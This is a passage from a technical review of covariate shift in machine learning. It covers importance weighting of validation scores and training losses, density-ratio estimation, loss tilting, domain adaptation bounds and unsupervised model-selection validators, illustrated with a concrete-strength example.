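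In small samples, the errors of a weighted score are also skewed. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, simulated 10,000 validation sets from a source distribution narrower than the target. Most sets gave slight underestimates of the target risk, and a few gave large overestimates. With two points per set, about twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it, and this led to worse choices of hyperparameter. The skew had nearly disappeared with 32 points per set, though Kouw and Loog expect problems with more inputs to need more data.

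A sparse region prolongs this effect. In the concrete example, about two-thirds of validation sets of 100 specimens contain no old specimen that the old model gets wrong. The model's weighted error is then around 6% instead of 14%. In the remaining third, each such mistake adds 20 percentage points.

Kouw, Krijthe and Loog reduce the noise with a control variate, a quantity whose true average the developer knows and whose sample average tends to be wrong in the same direction as the score. The weights themselves qualify, since their average over the source is 1. If 14 of 500 specimens are old instead of the expected 10, the average weight is about 1.16, which shows that old specimens count for too much. The corrected score is

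average of w·ℓ − β·(w − 1),

where the best β is the covariance of w·ℓ with w, divided by the variance of w. In the concrete example, this lowers the standard error of the new model's score from 8.5 to 6.3 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n is simpler and gives 6.9 points.

Kouw and colleagues tested the correction by using it to choose how strongly to regularise a linear classifier, with 50 source points from a simulated problem. Over 100,000 repetitions, the correction made almost no difference on average. In the 10% of datasets with the most variable weights, however, ordinary weighted cross-validation chose much worse classifiers, while the corrected version did not.

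### Estimating the density ratio

These calculations assume that the developer knows w, but it usually has to be estimated from data. One could estimate the source and target densities separately and take their ratio. This works poorly with many input variables, because density estimation is hard and a small error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the ratio.

A classifier avoids estimating either density. The developer labels every input as source or target, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and converts its probabilities into weights:

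w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · P(target | x)/P(source | x),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs. With equal numbers, a weight of 20 corresponds to a target probability of 95.2%, and a weight of 40 to 97.6%. An error of 2.4 percentage points in the probability therefore doubles the weight. The same error at a weight of 1 changes it by only about 10%. Estimates are most fragile exactly where source points are few, and those are the points that dominate the score.

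Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, fit the ratio directly. They model w as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs. They choose the heights that maximise the average of log w over the target inputs, while keeping the average of w over the source inputs equal to 1. Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights to make the weighted source averages of many functions of the inputs agree with their target averages.

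Each method of estimating the weights has its own settings, such as the kernel width. Importance-weighted cross-validation cannot choose these settings because it needs the weights to compute a score. Direct fitting can choose them by holding out some target inputs and scoring each setting by log w on those inputs.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmark datasets with 100 labelled source points each, using the weights in both training and cross-validation. Relative to no weighting, fitting the weights directly reduced test error by 5% on average, while estimating them with a classifier or from separate density estimates raised it by 7%. Kernel mean matching produced anything from a 2% reduction to a 20% increase, depending on the kernel width, which the method gives no way to choose. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* adds that the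 variance of the estimated weights passes directly into the weighted validation score.

#### Ratios without an upper limit

The theory behind direct fitting assumes that the true ratio has an upper limit, which excludes the sparsest regions. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, remove this assumption by first estimating a relative density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

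φ(x) = w(x)/(α·w(x) + 1 − α).

Here α is the target's share of the mixture, and φ never exceeds 1/α, however large w becomes. The method estimates φ, caps the estimate slightly below 1/α, and converts the result back into an estimate of w. The cap rises as the sample grows.

With α = ½, φ is twice the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to "target" on equal samples, so converting it back magnifies errors in the same way. The cap keeps them under control, at a price. If the m-th moment of w is finite and φ has smoothness ι (at least ½), the error of the estimated ratio shrinks as n^(−r), with

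r = (ι/(2ι + 1))·(1 − 4/m).

The guarantee is therefore vacuous unless w has finite moments beyond the fourth. This condition is much stronger than the finite second moment required for a weighted score when the developer knows w.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how many unlabelled inputs a regression needs to learn nearly as fast with estimated weights as with known ones. If all moments are finite, n labelled points require about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled points would need a million unlabelled inputs at ι = ½, or about 32,000 at ι = 1. Collecting that many inputs is realistic for web text, but not for concrete specimens that someone has to mix and cure. The results are theoretical and concern training with weights, so they are only a rough guide to how many unlabelled inputs a validation score would need.

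### Clipping and flattening

A common response to large weights is to limit them. Clipping replaces w with min(w, θ) for a threshold θ, and flattening replaces w with w^λ for a λ between 0 and 1. Both reduce the variance but move the score back towards the source's proportions, which introduces bias.

The table shows the trade-off for the two concrete models, assuming 500 specimens and independent mistakes. The difference is the new model's score minus the old model's, so it should be positive. The last column uses a normal approximation.

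| Weights | Weight of an old specimen | Expected difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Chance of choosing the right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1.5 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 62% |
| Clipped at 5 | 5 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Clipped at 10 | 10 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 80% |
| Full | 20 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 84% |

The full weights lead to the best choice of model here, even though they are noisy. All the evidence against the new model comes from old specimens, and clipping reduces that evidence faster than it reduces the noise. With a clipping threshold below 2.4, or λ below about 0.39, the score favours the wrong model however much data the developer collects.

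Clipping the weights can make the estimate of a model's error more or less accurate, depending on the threshold. Clipping at 15 lowers the new model's expected score from 22.8% to 18.3%, but it reduces the root-mean-square error of the estimate from 8.5 to 7.8 points. Clipping at 10 increases the root-mean-square error to 10 points.

In a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, clipping changed nothing until they clipped the largest 1% of weights, and then the results got worse. They expect clipping to help more when large weights are estimation errors rather than true values. As an alternative, they grouped points with similar weights, gave each point its group's average weight, and chose the number of groups by cross-validation. As the training set grew, the error fell faster with this method than with full weights.

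Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues also recommend slightly limiting the weights in cross-validation, but point out that this adds another setting to choose. Choosing it well requires an estimate of target risk, which the developer lacks.

### When the sparse region has no source points

Suppose the source contains no old concrete, while old specimens still make up 40% of the target. Every young specimen then has a weight of 0.6/1 = 0.6. The expected weighted error is 0.6 × 8% = 4.8% for the new model and 0.6 × 10% = 6.0% for the old model, but their true target errors are 22.8% and 14.0%.

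In general, if a share τ of the target lies outside the source's support and the model's mean loss there is m_f, the expected weighted score is

R_T(f) − τ·m_f.

Regions with no source data add nothing to the score, as if the model made no errors there. In this example, the score is even lower than the unweighted error of 8%, and it still ranks the wrong model first. Dividing by the sum of the weights returns the figures to 8% and 10%, the error rates on young concrete alone.

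The same thing can happen by chance when the source merely has few old specimens. A random sample of 100 contains no old specimens about 13% of the time.

If the developer knows the true weights, their average over the source reveals the missing coverage, because it is 0.6 instead of 1. Estimated weights may not reveal it, because direct fitting forces their average over the source to equal 1 whether or not the source covers the target. Evaluating the estimated ratio at the target inputs is safer. Very large values there suggest missing coverage, though an estimator that has to extrapolate may still produce ordinary ones.

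### Starting from the target inputs

Unlabelled target inputs can also be used without weighting. Statisticians had corrected other selection criteria for covariate shift before 2007, but Sugiyama and colleagues note that the corrected criteria applied only to particular settings, such as linear regression, and not to classification.

A more general approach is to predict the loss itself. The developer fits a second model, g(x), to the held-out source losses and averages its predictions over the target inputs. Viel's nearest-neighbour matching is a simple version that gives each target input the loss of the closest source point. In the example, g would be the average loss in each region, and the estimate would be 0.6 times the error rate on young specimens plus 0.4 times the rate on old ones. The standard error of this estimate for the new model is about 6.3 points, the same as with the control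 variate.

If g is wrong, so is the estimate. A doubly robust estimator adds a weighted correction:

average of g(x) over the target + average of w(x)·(ℓ − g(x)) over the source.

The correction removes any error in g on average if w is right, and it averages zero if g is right, whatever the weights. The developer has to fit g and w on separate data. The variance now depends on how far the losses are from g, not on their full size, so a good loss model makes large weights less harmful. The gain is limited for classification, because even a perfect g predicts only the chance of a mistake. On old concrete, the new model is wrong 45% of the time, and no g based on the region alone can predict which specimens the model will misclassify.

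If a region has no source points, g has to extrapolate there, just as the original model does. For example, a decision tree g fitted to data on concrete up to 28 days old predicts the same loss at 90 days as at 28 days, however large the true loss is.

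## Reweighting the training loss

A developer who knows the density ratio can also use it earlier, when fitting the model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the source examples. Weighted training multiplies each example's loss by w(x), so it minimises an estimate of the target risk:

(1/n) Σ w(x_i)·ℓ(f(x_i), y_i).

Reweighting helps most when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between input and output. Such a model must be wrong for some inputs, and the weights determine which ones. If the model can represent the true relation, the weights mainly add variance. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this argument to Shimodaira (2000), who studied weighted maximum likelihood. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) also credits Shimodaira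 with identifying the density ratio as the best weight once the sample is large enough.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose again that the strength of concrete is 12·ln(age) MPa and that a developer fits a straight line in age. Specimens are 7, 28 or 90 days old, and these ages make up 49%, 49% and 2% of the source, and 30%, 30% and 40% of the target. The weights are therefore the same as before, 0.61 for a young specimen and 20 for an old one. The table shows the two fitted lines, assuming plenty of data and no measurement noise.

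| | True strength (MPa) | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23.4 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| 28 days | 40.0 | 37.1 | 34.5 |
| 90 days | 54.0 | 71.6 | 55.0 |
| Root-mean-square error on source | | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Root-mean-square error on target | | 11.3 | 3.8 |

The unweighted line is within 3 MPa on young concrete but 18 MPa too high at 90 days. The weighted line is less accurate on young concrete but off by only 1 MPa at 90 days.

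A developer who used ordinary validation to decide whether to weight would reject the better line. The same problem arises beyond this example because, with enough data, unweighted training finds the line with the lowest source risk, so no other line can beat it on source validation data. A weighted validation score would favour the weighted line.

If the developer uses the logarithm of age as the input, a straight line can pass through all three points, and any positive weights give the same line. The weights matter only because real measurements are noisy. With noise variance σ² and n specimens, the excess target error is about 4.0σ²/n for the unweighted fit and 17.6σ²/n for the weighted fit. Because the weighted fit relies heavily on the few old specimens, it is only as accurate as an unweighted fit to less than a quarter of the data.

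A flexible model may also gain little from weights. Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, predicted the financial literacy of students in Belgium's Walloon region from test results in the Flemish region. Their model, which adds up many small decision trees, performed about the same with and without weights. They suggest that the shift may have been mild. They point out that weights offer no direct benefit for individual predictions if a model can learn the expected output at each input from source data alone. But no Walloon scores exist, so the comparison could not measure the error on the Walloon students.

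### When kernel regression needs weights

Kernel ridge regression is much more flexible than a straight line. It chooses the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions and λ sets how heavily to penalise roughness. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, worked out when this method needs weights. They assume that the true function has a finite norm, so the model is correctly specified.

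If the density ratio never exceeds some number B, the method needs no weights. The mean square of any function over the target is then at most B times its mean square over the source. A fit that is close to the truth on the source therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from it on the target. For a common family of kernels, the unweighted fit has an excess target error of at most about

(σ²B·log n / n)^(2α/(2α+1)),

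where a larger α means a smoother class of functions. In the worst case over shifts with the same B, no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor.

The unweighted method is guaranteed to be optimal only with the right λ, which shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/(2α+1)) as B grows. With α = 1 and B = 20, as in the concrete example, λ should be about 2.7 times smaller than without a shift. A developer who tunes λ using the unweighted validation score on source data will tend to choose a value that is too large for the target, just as the nearest-neighbour developer chose too many neighbours. The bound on target error then grows in proportion to B instead of B^(2/3).

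A closely related method assumes the developer knows the norm of the true function, and chooses the function with the lowest training error among those with no larger norm. Without a shift, this works as well as the penalised fit. But Ma and colleagues construct shifts, with B growing as n^(2/3), under which this method's worst-case target error never approaches zero, while the error of the penalised fit falls as n^(−2/9). In their simulations of these shifts, the norm of the penalised fit grew with B, so predicting well in the sparse region required a fit rougher than the true function.

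Weights become useful in this theory when the density ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, as with the two nearly identical Gaussians in the section on validation scores. In such cases, Ma and colleagues weight the training loss and truncate the weights at √(nV²), where V² is an upper bound on E_S[w²]. For kernels that meet a further technical condition, this method achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, with V² in place of B.

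With 500 specimens and a second moment of 8.4, the truncation limit is about 65, so the weight of 20 in the concrete example would not change. The developer must know the density ratio to use this method, but only B to use the unweighted one.

Flexible models can be misspecified too. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* gives the example of a model that assumes a continuous function when the true one has jumps.

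### Networks that fit every training example

Many neural networks have enough parameters to fit all their training examples, so there is no unavoidable error for reweighting to shift from some examples to others. With squared error, a network that reproduces every training output has zero loss however the examples are weighted.

Classifiers usually minimise a loss that approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights keep some influence, but it fades. Suppose the loss on example i is exp(−R·m_i). Here m_i is the margin, which measures how far the example is on the correct side of the decision boundary, and R is the overall scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying by a weight gives

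w_i·exp(−R·m_i) = exp(−R·(m_i − ln(w_i)/R)).

Giving example i a weight of w_i has the same effect as subtracting ln(w_i)/R from its margin. For a weight of 256, the subtracted amount is 0.55 when R = 10 but 0.0055 when R = 1,000. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further training keeps reducing the loss by increasing R. The examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss, and a linear classifier approaches the boundary that maximises the smallest margin, whatever the weights.

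Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), that number had no clear relation to the class weights. Networks trained with different class weights also agreed about individual images roughly as often as networks that differed only in their random seed.

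The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and the network could still fit all the labels. They flipped labels to address the objection that cats and dogs are distinguishable in principle, so a good classifier should ignore the weights anyway.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. In one experiment, a language model was trained to recognise paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically train such a model for three or four epochs, so weights can still matter in a network trained for the usual time.

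Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later proved that a linear classifier approaches the same boundary under any bounded positive weights, provided that some straight boundary separates the classes. Their bound on the remaining difference after t training steps shrinks as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the model has to make some errors and the weights continue to affect the solution, as in Shimodaira's case.

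Xu, Ye and Ruan show that when a nonlinear network separates the training data and regularisation becomes very weak, the smallest margin approaches the same maximum for any bounded weights. The proof covers a restricted class of networks, without the constant bias terms that most networks include.

#### Early stopping and L2 regularisation

Early stopping ends training before R has grown very large, and L2 regularisation limits R by penalising the squared size of the parameters, so both preserve some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not penalise large parameters. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout did not.

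A weight of 20 could therefore have a large or a small effect depending on the L2 penalty and the number of epochs, which seem unrelated to the shift. The developer has to tune these settings for the target, but choosing them by an ordinary validation score tunes them for the source. Xu, Ye and Ruan add that limiting R also changes the margins, so strengthening the effect of the weights does not guarantee better predictions.

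Instead of reweighting the loss, the developer can discard examples from the dense region. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class from the training set, the network's predictions changed, and weighting the loss did not undo the change. But discarding leaves little training data when the sparse region has few examples. If 10 of 500 concrete specimens are old, the developer would have to cut the training set to 25 specimens to make old concrete 40% of it.

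#### A replication in 2025

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three random seeds. The share of test images classified as dogs converged to one half for all weights by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. When the training set had unequal numbers of cats and dogs, weighting did not correct the imbalance, even with L2 regularisation.

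Vo also tried a covariate shift. The network had to distinguish animals from vehicles, and the mixture of cats and dogs among the animals, or of cars and trucks among the vehicles, differed between training and test data. Accuracy was about 50.3% for every method, including training without a shift. Guessing would give 50%, so the test provides almost no evidence about weighting.

The other experiments with deep networks weighted examples by class rather than by input density, so they provide little direct evidence about sparse regions. But Xu, Ye and Ruan's results hold for any bounded positive weights, so the same fading should occur with density ratios.

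### Averaging over degrees of weighting

The flattened weight w^λ, with λ between 0 and 1, is a compromise between no weighting (λ = 0) and full weighting (λ = 1). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* traces its use in training to Shimodaira's paper. The best λ depends on how wrong the model is and how noisy the data are, neither of which the developer knows.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at each of 11 values of λ from 0 to 1 and average the fits instead of choosing one. They set each fit's share of the average by minimising a variance penalty plus the mean squared difference, over unlabelled target inputs, between the average's predictions and those of the fully weighted fit. They use the fully weighted fit as the reference because it is fitted for the target distribution, even though it is noisy.

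They prove that, if the model is misspecified and the density ratio is bounded, the method's average of these fits does about as well in large samples as the best possible average. If the model is correct, the unweighted fit has the lowest expected target error of all the averages, and with a large enough variance penalty the method gives nearly all the weight in the average to fits with λ close to 0.

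Zhang and colleagues tested the method on American birth records, with 2016 births as the source and 2024 births as the target. They predicted birth weight from characteristics of the mother, the pregnancy and the infant. The table shows how much each method's mean squared error exceeded the best method's, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

| Source records | Averaged fits | λ chosen by weighted cross-validation | No weighting | Full weighting |
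|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Full weighting was worse than no weighting at every sample size, and clipping the largest tenth of the weights barely helped. Averaging was best throughout, but its advantage was small. With 200 records, its mean squared error was lower than that of no weighting by about 0.0004 kg², the square of about 19 grams.

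Weighting did better in their simulations when the data contained less noise. The true function included cubic terms and an interaction that the linear model left out. With few source points and a lot of noise, the unweighted fit was hard to beat. As the noise fell, so did the variance added by weighting, but the error from the missing terms remained, and fits with stronger weights became more competitive.

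### Loss tilting

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, propose a method, target-induced loss tilting, that never estimates the density ratio. It trains two models together, a main model f and an auxiliary model b, by minimising

(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) + b(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/m) Σ b(x̃_j)²,

where the x̃_j are m unlabelled target inputs. The developer then discards b and uses f alone. Where source data are common and target data are rare, b can correct the errors of f at little cost. Where target data are common, a large b is expensive, so f has to fit the outputs itself.

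This amounts to a form of weighting. Let h be the error of f at some input. The objective there is p_S·(h + b)² + λ·p_T·b², which is smallest when b = −h·p_S/(p_S + λp_T). Substituting this value and dividing by λ leaves

p_S · w/(1 + λw) · h².

The method therefore gives each squared error an effective weight of w/(1 + λw), assuming that b is flexible enough to take its best value everywhere. This weight never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the weight of an old specimen falls from 20 to 6.7, while the weight of a young one only falls from 0.61 to 0.58. The method approaches full weighting when λ is very small and no weighting when λ is very large.

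In one experiment, Yamamoto and Wainwright trained a small neural network on 4,096-dimensional inputs and moved the source mean up to three standard deviations from the target mean. For the largest shift, the Gaussian formula gives a second moment of about 8,100, which is far too large for 1,024 source examples. Training with the exact density ratio deteriorated rapidly as the shift grew. Loss tilting remained the most stable of the methods, and its gains were clearest under the larger shifts.

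Another experiment shows how the gain from loss tilting depends on coverage. The target inputs were uniform on [0, 1], while all but a fraction 1/L of the source inputs were at zero, where they gave no information about the function. The error grew in proportion to L with unweighted training and to L^(4/5) with loss tilting. At L = 20, these are factors of 20 and about 11.

They also trained a small image classifier on clean photographs and tested it on darker, blurred ones. Two versions of loss tilting clearly outperformed ordinary training when the corruption was moderate or strong. With no corruption, and so no shift to correct, one version did slightly worse than ordinary training. Clean photographs rarely resemble heavily blurred ones, so the training and test supports probably overlapped little in the strongest tests, and weighting may not fully explain the gain.

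Yamamoto and Wainwright used labelled target data to choose λ in the image experiment, and 128 labelled target examples to tune all the methods in the 4,096-dimensional experiment. A developer without target labels would have to choose λ some other way and might not achieve the same gains, although the image results varied little over a broad middle range of λ.

### When there is nothing to reweight

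Weights cannot add information about a region that the source never sampled. Suppose half the source specimens are 7 days old and half are 28 days old, while 40% of target specimens are 90 days old and the rest are split evenly between 7 and 28 days. Every source specimen then has a weight of 0.6, and equal weights leave the fit unchanged. A straight line in age passes exactly through the known strengths at 7 and 28 days, so its error on source validation data is zero, but it predicts 89 MPa at 90 days, where the true strength is 54 MPa.

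Loss tilting also gives no weight to the error of f where p_S = 0, however common such inputs are in the target, although its effective weights stay bounded even if the source and target do not overlap at all. When there is too little overlap, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues recommend that developers consider restricting predictions to the regions that the source covers well.

To predict outside those regions, the developer needs new data or a justified assumption about the function, for example that strength rises logarithmically with age.

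## Choosing an adapted model without target labels

A developer who has plenty of target inputs but no target labels can try unsupervised domain adaptation. Most deep-learning versions do not weight the source examples. They learn a mapping φ that turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, in which source and target data look alike. A classifier f, trained on the labelled source data, then predicts the label from the representation. Training minimises

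R_S(f∘φ) + α · (distance between the source and target distributions of φ(x)),

where f∘φ means applying φ and then f, and α sets how strongly to enforce the match. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), one of the best-known methods, measures the distance with a second classifier that separates source representations from target ones. Training adjusts φ so that this second classifier does badly.

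Adapting a model with unlabelled target data can work well. One standard test has handwritten digits on a plain background as the source and digits over photographs as the target. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) report in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that earlier studies reached a target accuracy of over 55% with source data alone, over 80% when unlabelled target images were added, and over 95% with target labels.

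But the developer still has to choose α, the learning rate and when to stop training, with no target labels to check the result.

### The adaptation bound

The usual justification for these methods is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues first proved in 2006. For any classifier h in a class H,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + λ.

D measures the distance between the two input distributions. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

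To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

The developer can estimate R_S(h) from held-out source data and D from unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on target labels. If no classifier does well on both the source and target distributions, λ is large and the bound guarantees little.

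A learned mapping changes D and λ because it restricts the available classifiers to those that take φ(x) as input instead of x. Johansson and colleagues show that this can lower D and raise λ, but never the reverse. Training reduces the two measurable terms, but the objective doesn't prevent λ from rising by more than those terms fall.

### How alignment can raise target error

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input variable. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −½ and 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is always right in both domains, so λ = 0.

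Suppose the mapping adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But the source label is now 1 above ½, while the target label is 1 below ½. Any prediction is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so R_S + R_T = 1 for every classifier. A classifier with a perfect source validation score gets every target input wrong. The mapping raised λ from 0 to 1 by turning a covariate shift into a conditional shift.

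Predicting concrete strength is a less artificial example. Suppose every source specimen is 28 days old, every target specimen is 90 days old, and both groups use the same mixes. A mapping that drops age makes the two distributions identical without increasing source error, but the model then predicts 28-day strengths for 90-day concrete.

Johansson and colleagues show that the available data may not be enough to identify the good mapping. Their inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half. Source points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points in the other two. A mapping that keeps only the vertical coordinate allows perfect predictions everywhere. A mapping that keeps only the horizontal coordinate also gives source and target identical distributions, and the rule "predict 1 on the left" then gets a perfect source score. Both mappings bring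 the training objective to zero, but that rule is always wrong on the target, where the upper points are on the right.

Differences in proportion cause problems even when the source covers the whole target. In the two-region example, old concrete makes up 2% of the source and 40% of the target. If the mapping keeps old and young source specimens apart and matches the two distributions exactly, only 2% of target specimens can lie among the old source specimens in the representation. The mapping must therefore place at least 38% of the target, nearly all of its old concrete, among young source specimens, and the classifier treats them as young concrete.

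The same counting argument applies to classes. If half of the source specimens and 70% of the target specimens pass a strength test, a classifier with no source error predicts "pass" for half the source. With an exact match, it also predicts "pass" for half the target, so it gets at least 20% of the target wrong.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also allows for an inexact match:

R_S + R_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)², provided d_Y ≥ d_Z.

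Here d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target label distributions, which runs from 0 to 1, and d_Z is the same distance between the representation distributions. For the strength test with an exact match, the bound is 1.5%, far weaker than the 20% from counting. But the bound rises as d_Z falls, so better alignment raises the minimum total error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that aligning representations while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when the label distributions differ.

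#### Digits with missing classes

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets that contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four source–target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations, then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Choosing the model with the highest source accuracy would therefore have meant choosing one whose target accuracy had already declined.

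Johansson and colleagues kept all ten digits in the source and removed them one by one from the target. When the source and target images were otherwise of the same kind, the source covered the target completely, so training on source data alone should have been enough. In this setting, DANN did steadily worse as more digits were removed. When the target images were digits over photographs, DANN helped when few digits were missing but eventually did no better than source-only training.

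They then kept each learned mapping and refitted only the final classifier, using target labels. The resulting models were almost as accurate as a model trained entirely on target labels. So the representation still separated the target digits from one another, and the errors came from where it placed them relative to the source digits.

#### A bound based on support

Johansson and colleagues argue that a method should penalise only missing coverage, since proportions can differ without harm where the source has enough data. They choose a threshold ε and weight source losses by the density ratio wherever the source density is at least ε. Elsewhere the weight is 1, and the bound adds the largest possible loss for the target's excess probability. In the two-region example, with ε high enough for old concrete to count as uncovered, the bound on the new model's error is

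0.6 × 8% + 0.02 × 45% + 0.38 × 100% = 43.7%.

The true error is 22.8%. This calculation uses the original inputs. A learned mapping adds a term to the bound for the information it discards, and the developer cannot measure this term without target labels. The term is zero if the mapping is invertible, because the original input can be recovered, but an invertible mapping cannot improve the overlap between source and target.

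### The impossibility results of 2010

A better method cannot always avoid these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance D and a small joint error λ. By the adaptation bound, the last two together are enough for learning. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If either is dropped, then for any method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and for samples of any size, there is a problem that meets the other two assumptions but on which the method misclassifies at least half the target with probability at least one half.

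A long row of closely spaced, numbered points shows why a small D and covariate shift are not enough. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered ones. If H contains only threshold rules, any two rules disagree on an interval. Every interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so D is close to zero. The target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both distributions. The method receives the same data either way, so whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

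The argument also applies to choosing a model. Suppose one candidate always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. Any score calculated from source data and target inputs is the same in both cases, so choosing by that score gives the wrong model in one of them.

The source and target distributions in this example share no points, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if each target point had a very small source probability. A source sample of realistic size would contain hardly any of those points, and a developer whose training data are sparse in one region is in the same situation.

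They also give a pair of problems in which a developer cannot tell whether to use weights, because the source data and target inputs are the same in both and only the target labels differ. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.7, so the classifier predicts 0 for every target input, while weighted training puts it at 1, so the classifier predicts 1. Weighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels agree with the source labels in that range, but raises it from zero to 100% if a conditional shift has flipped them.

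### Validators and their assumptions

A validator is any score for choosing among adapted models when target labels are missing. No validator can work on every problem, so each one relies on a further assumption, which can fail where training data are sparse.

#### Source accuracy

The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source data. Using it assumes that the best model on the source is also the best on the target. In the two-region example, this assumption fails simply because the regions' proportions differ between source and target. Aligning the distributions during adaptation also often lowers source accuracy somewhat, so this validator can rank the unadapted model above every adapted one.

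#### Target entropy

A classifier outputs a probability p_j for each class j. The entropy of these probabilities,

−Σ p_j log p_j,

is low when the classifier is confident. With two classes, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 0.20 for 95% and 5%. The validator averages it over the target inputs and selects the model with the lowest average.

Choosing the model whose target predictions have the lowest entropy assumes that confident predictions are usually right. Where source data are sparse, there are few labels to correct a model that is confidently wrong. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated example in which this method fails. The source data had two classes and the target data only one. DANN spread the target points over both source classes and misclassified many of them with high confidence, so the entropy was very low. A model trained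 only on source data classified the target points better but had higher entropy.

#### Soft neighbourhood density

Saito and colleagues propose a validator that measures how tightly the target points cluster. It treats the classifier's output probabilities for each target input as a vector, scales the vector to length 1, and computes the similarity S_ij of every pair of inputs as the product of their vectors. It then converts the similarities into weights,

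P_ij = exp(S_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(S_ik/τ), with k ≠ i and τ = 0.05,

and averages the entropy of each point's weights. The model with the highest average wins. Because τ is small, a neighbour whose similarity is lower by 0.1 gets only about a seventh of the weight. If a point has m equally close neighbours and all other points are far away, its entropy is log m, so large, tight clusters score well.

Unlike target entropy, the score falls when adaptation splits a natural cluster between two classes. It assumes that target points with similar outputs belong to the same class. Saito and colleagues expect this to hold when the classifier has learned the source data well, but where those data are sparse, training does little to make the classifier separate the classes. The score is also highest when the model gives every target input the same output. Saito and colleagues suggest watching the source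 training loss to detect this collapse, but that would not detect a model that fits the source data well and collapses only in the sparse region.

#### Reverse validation

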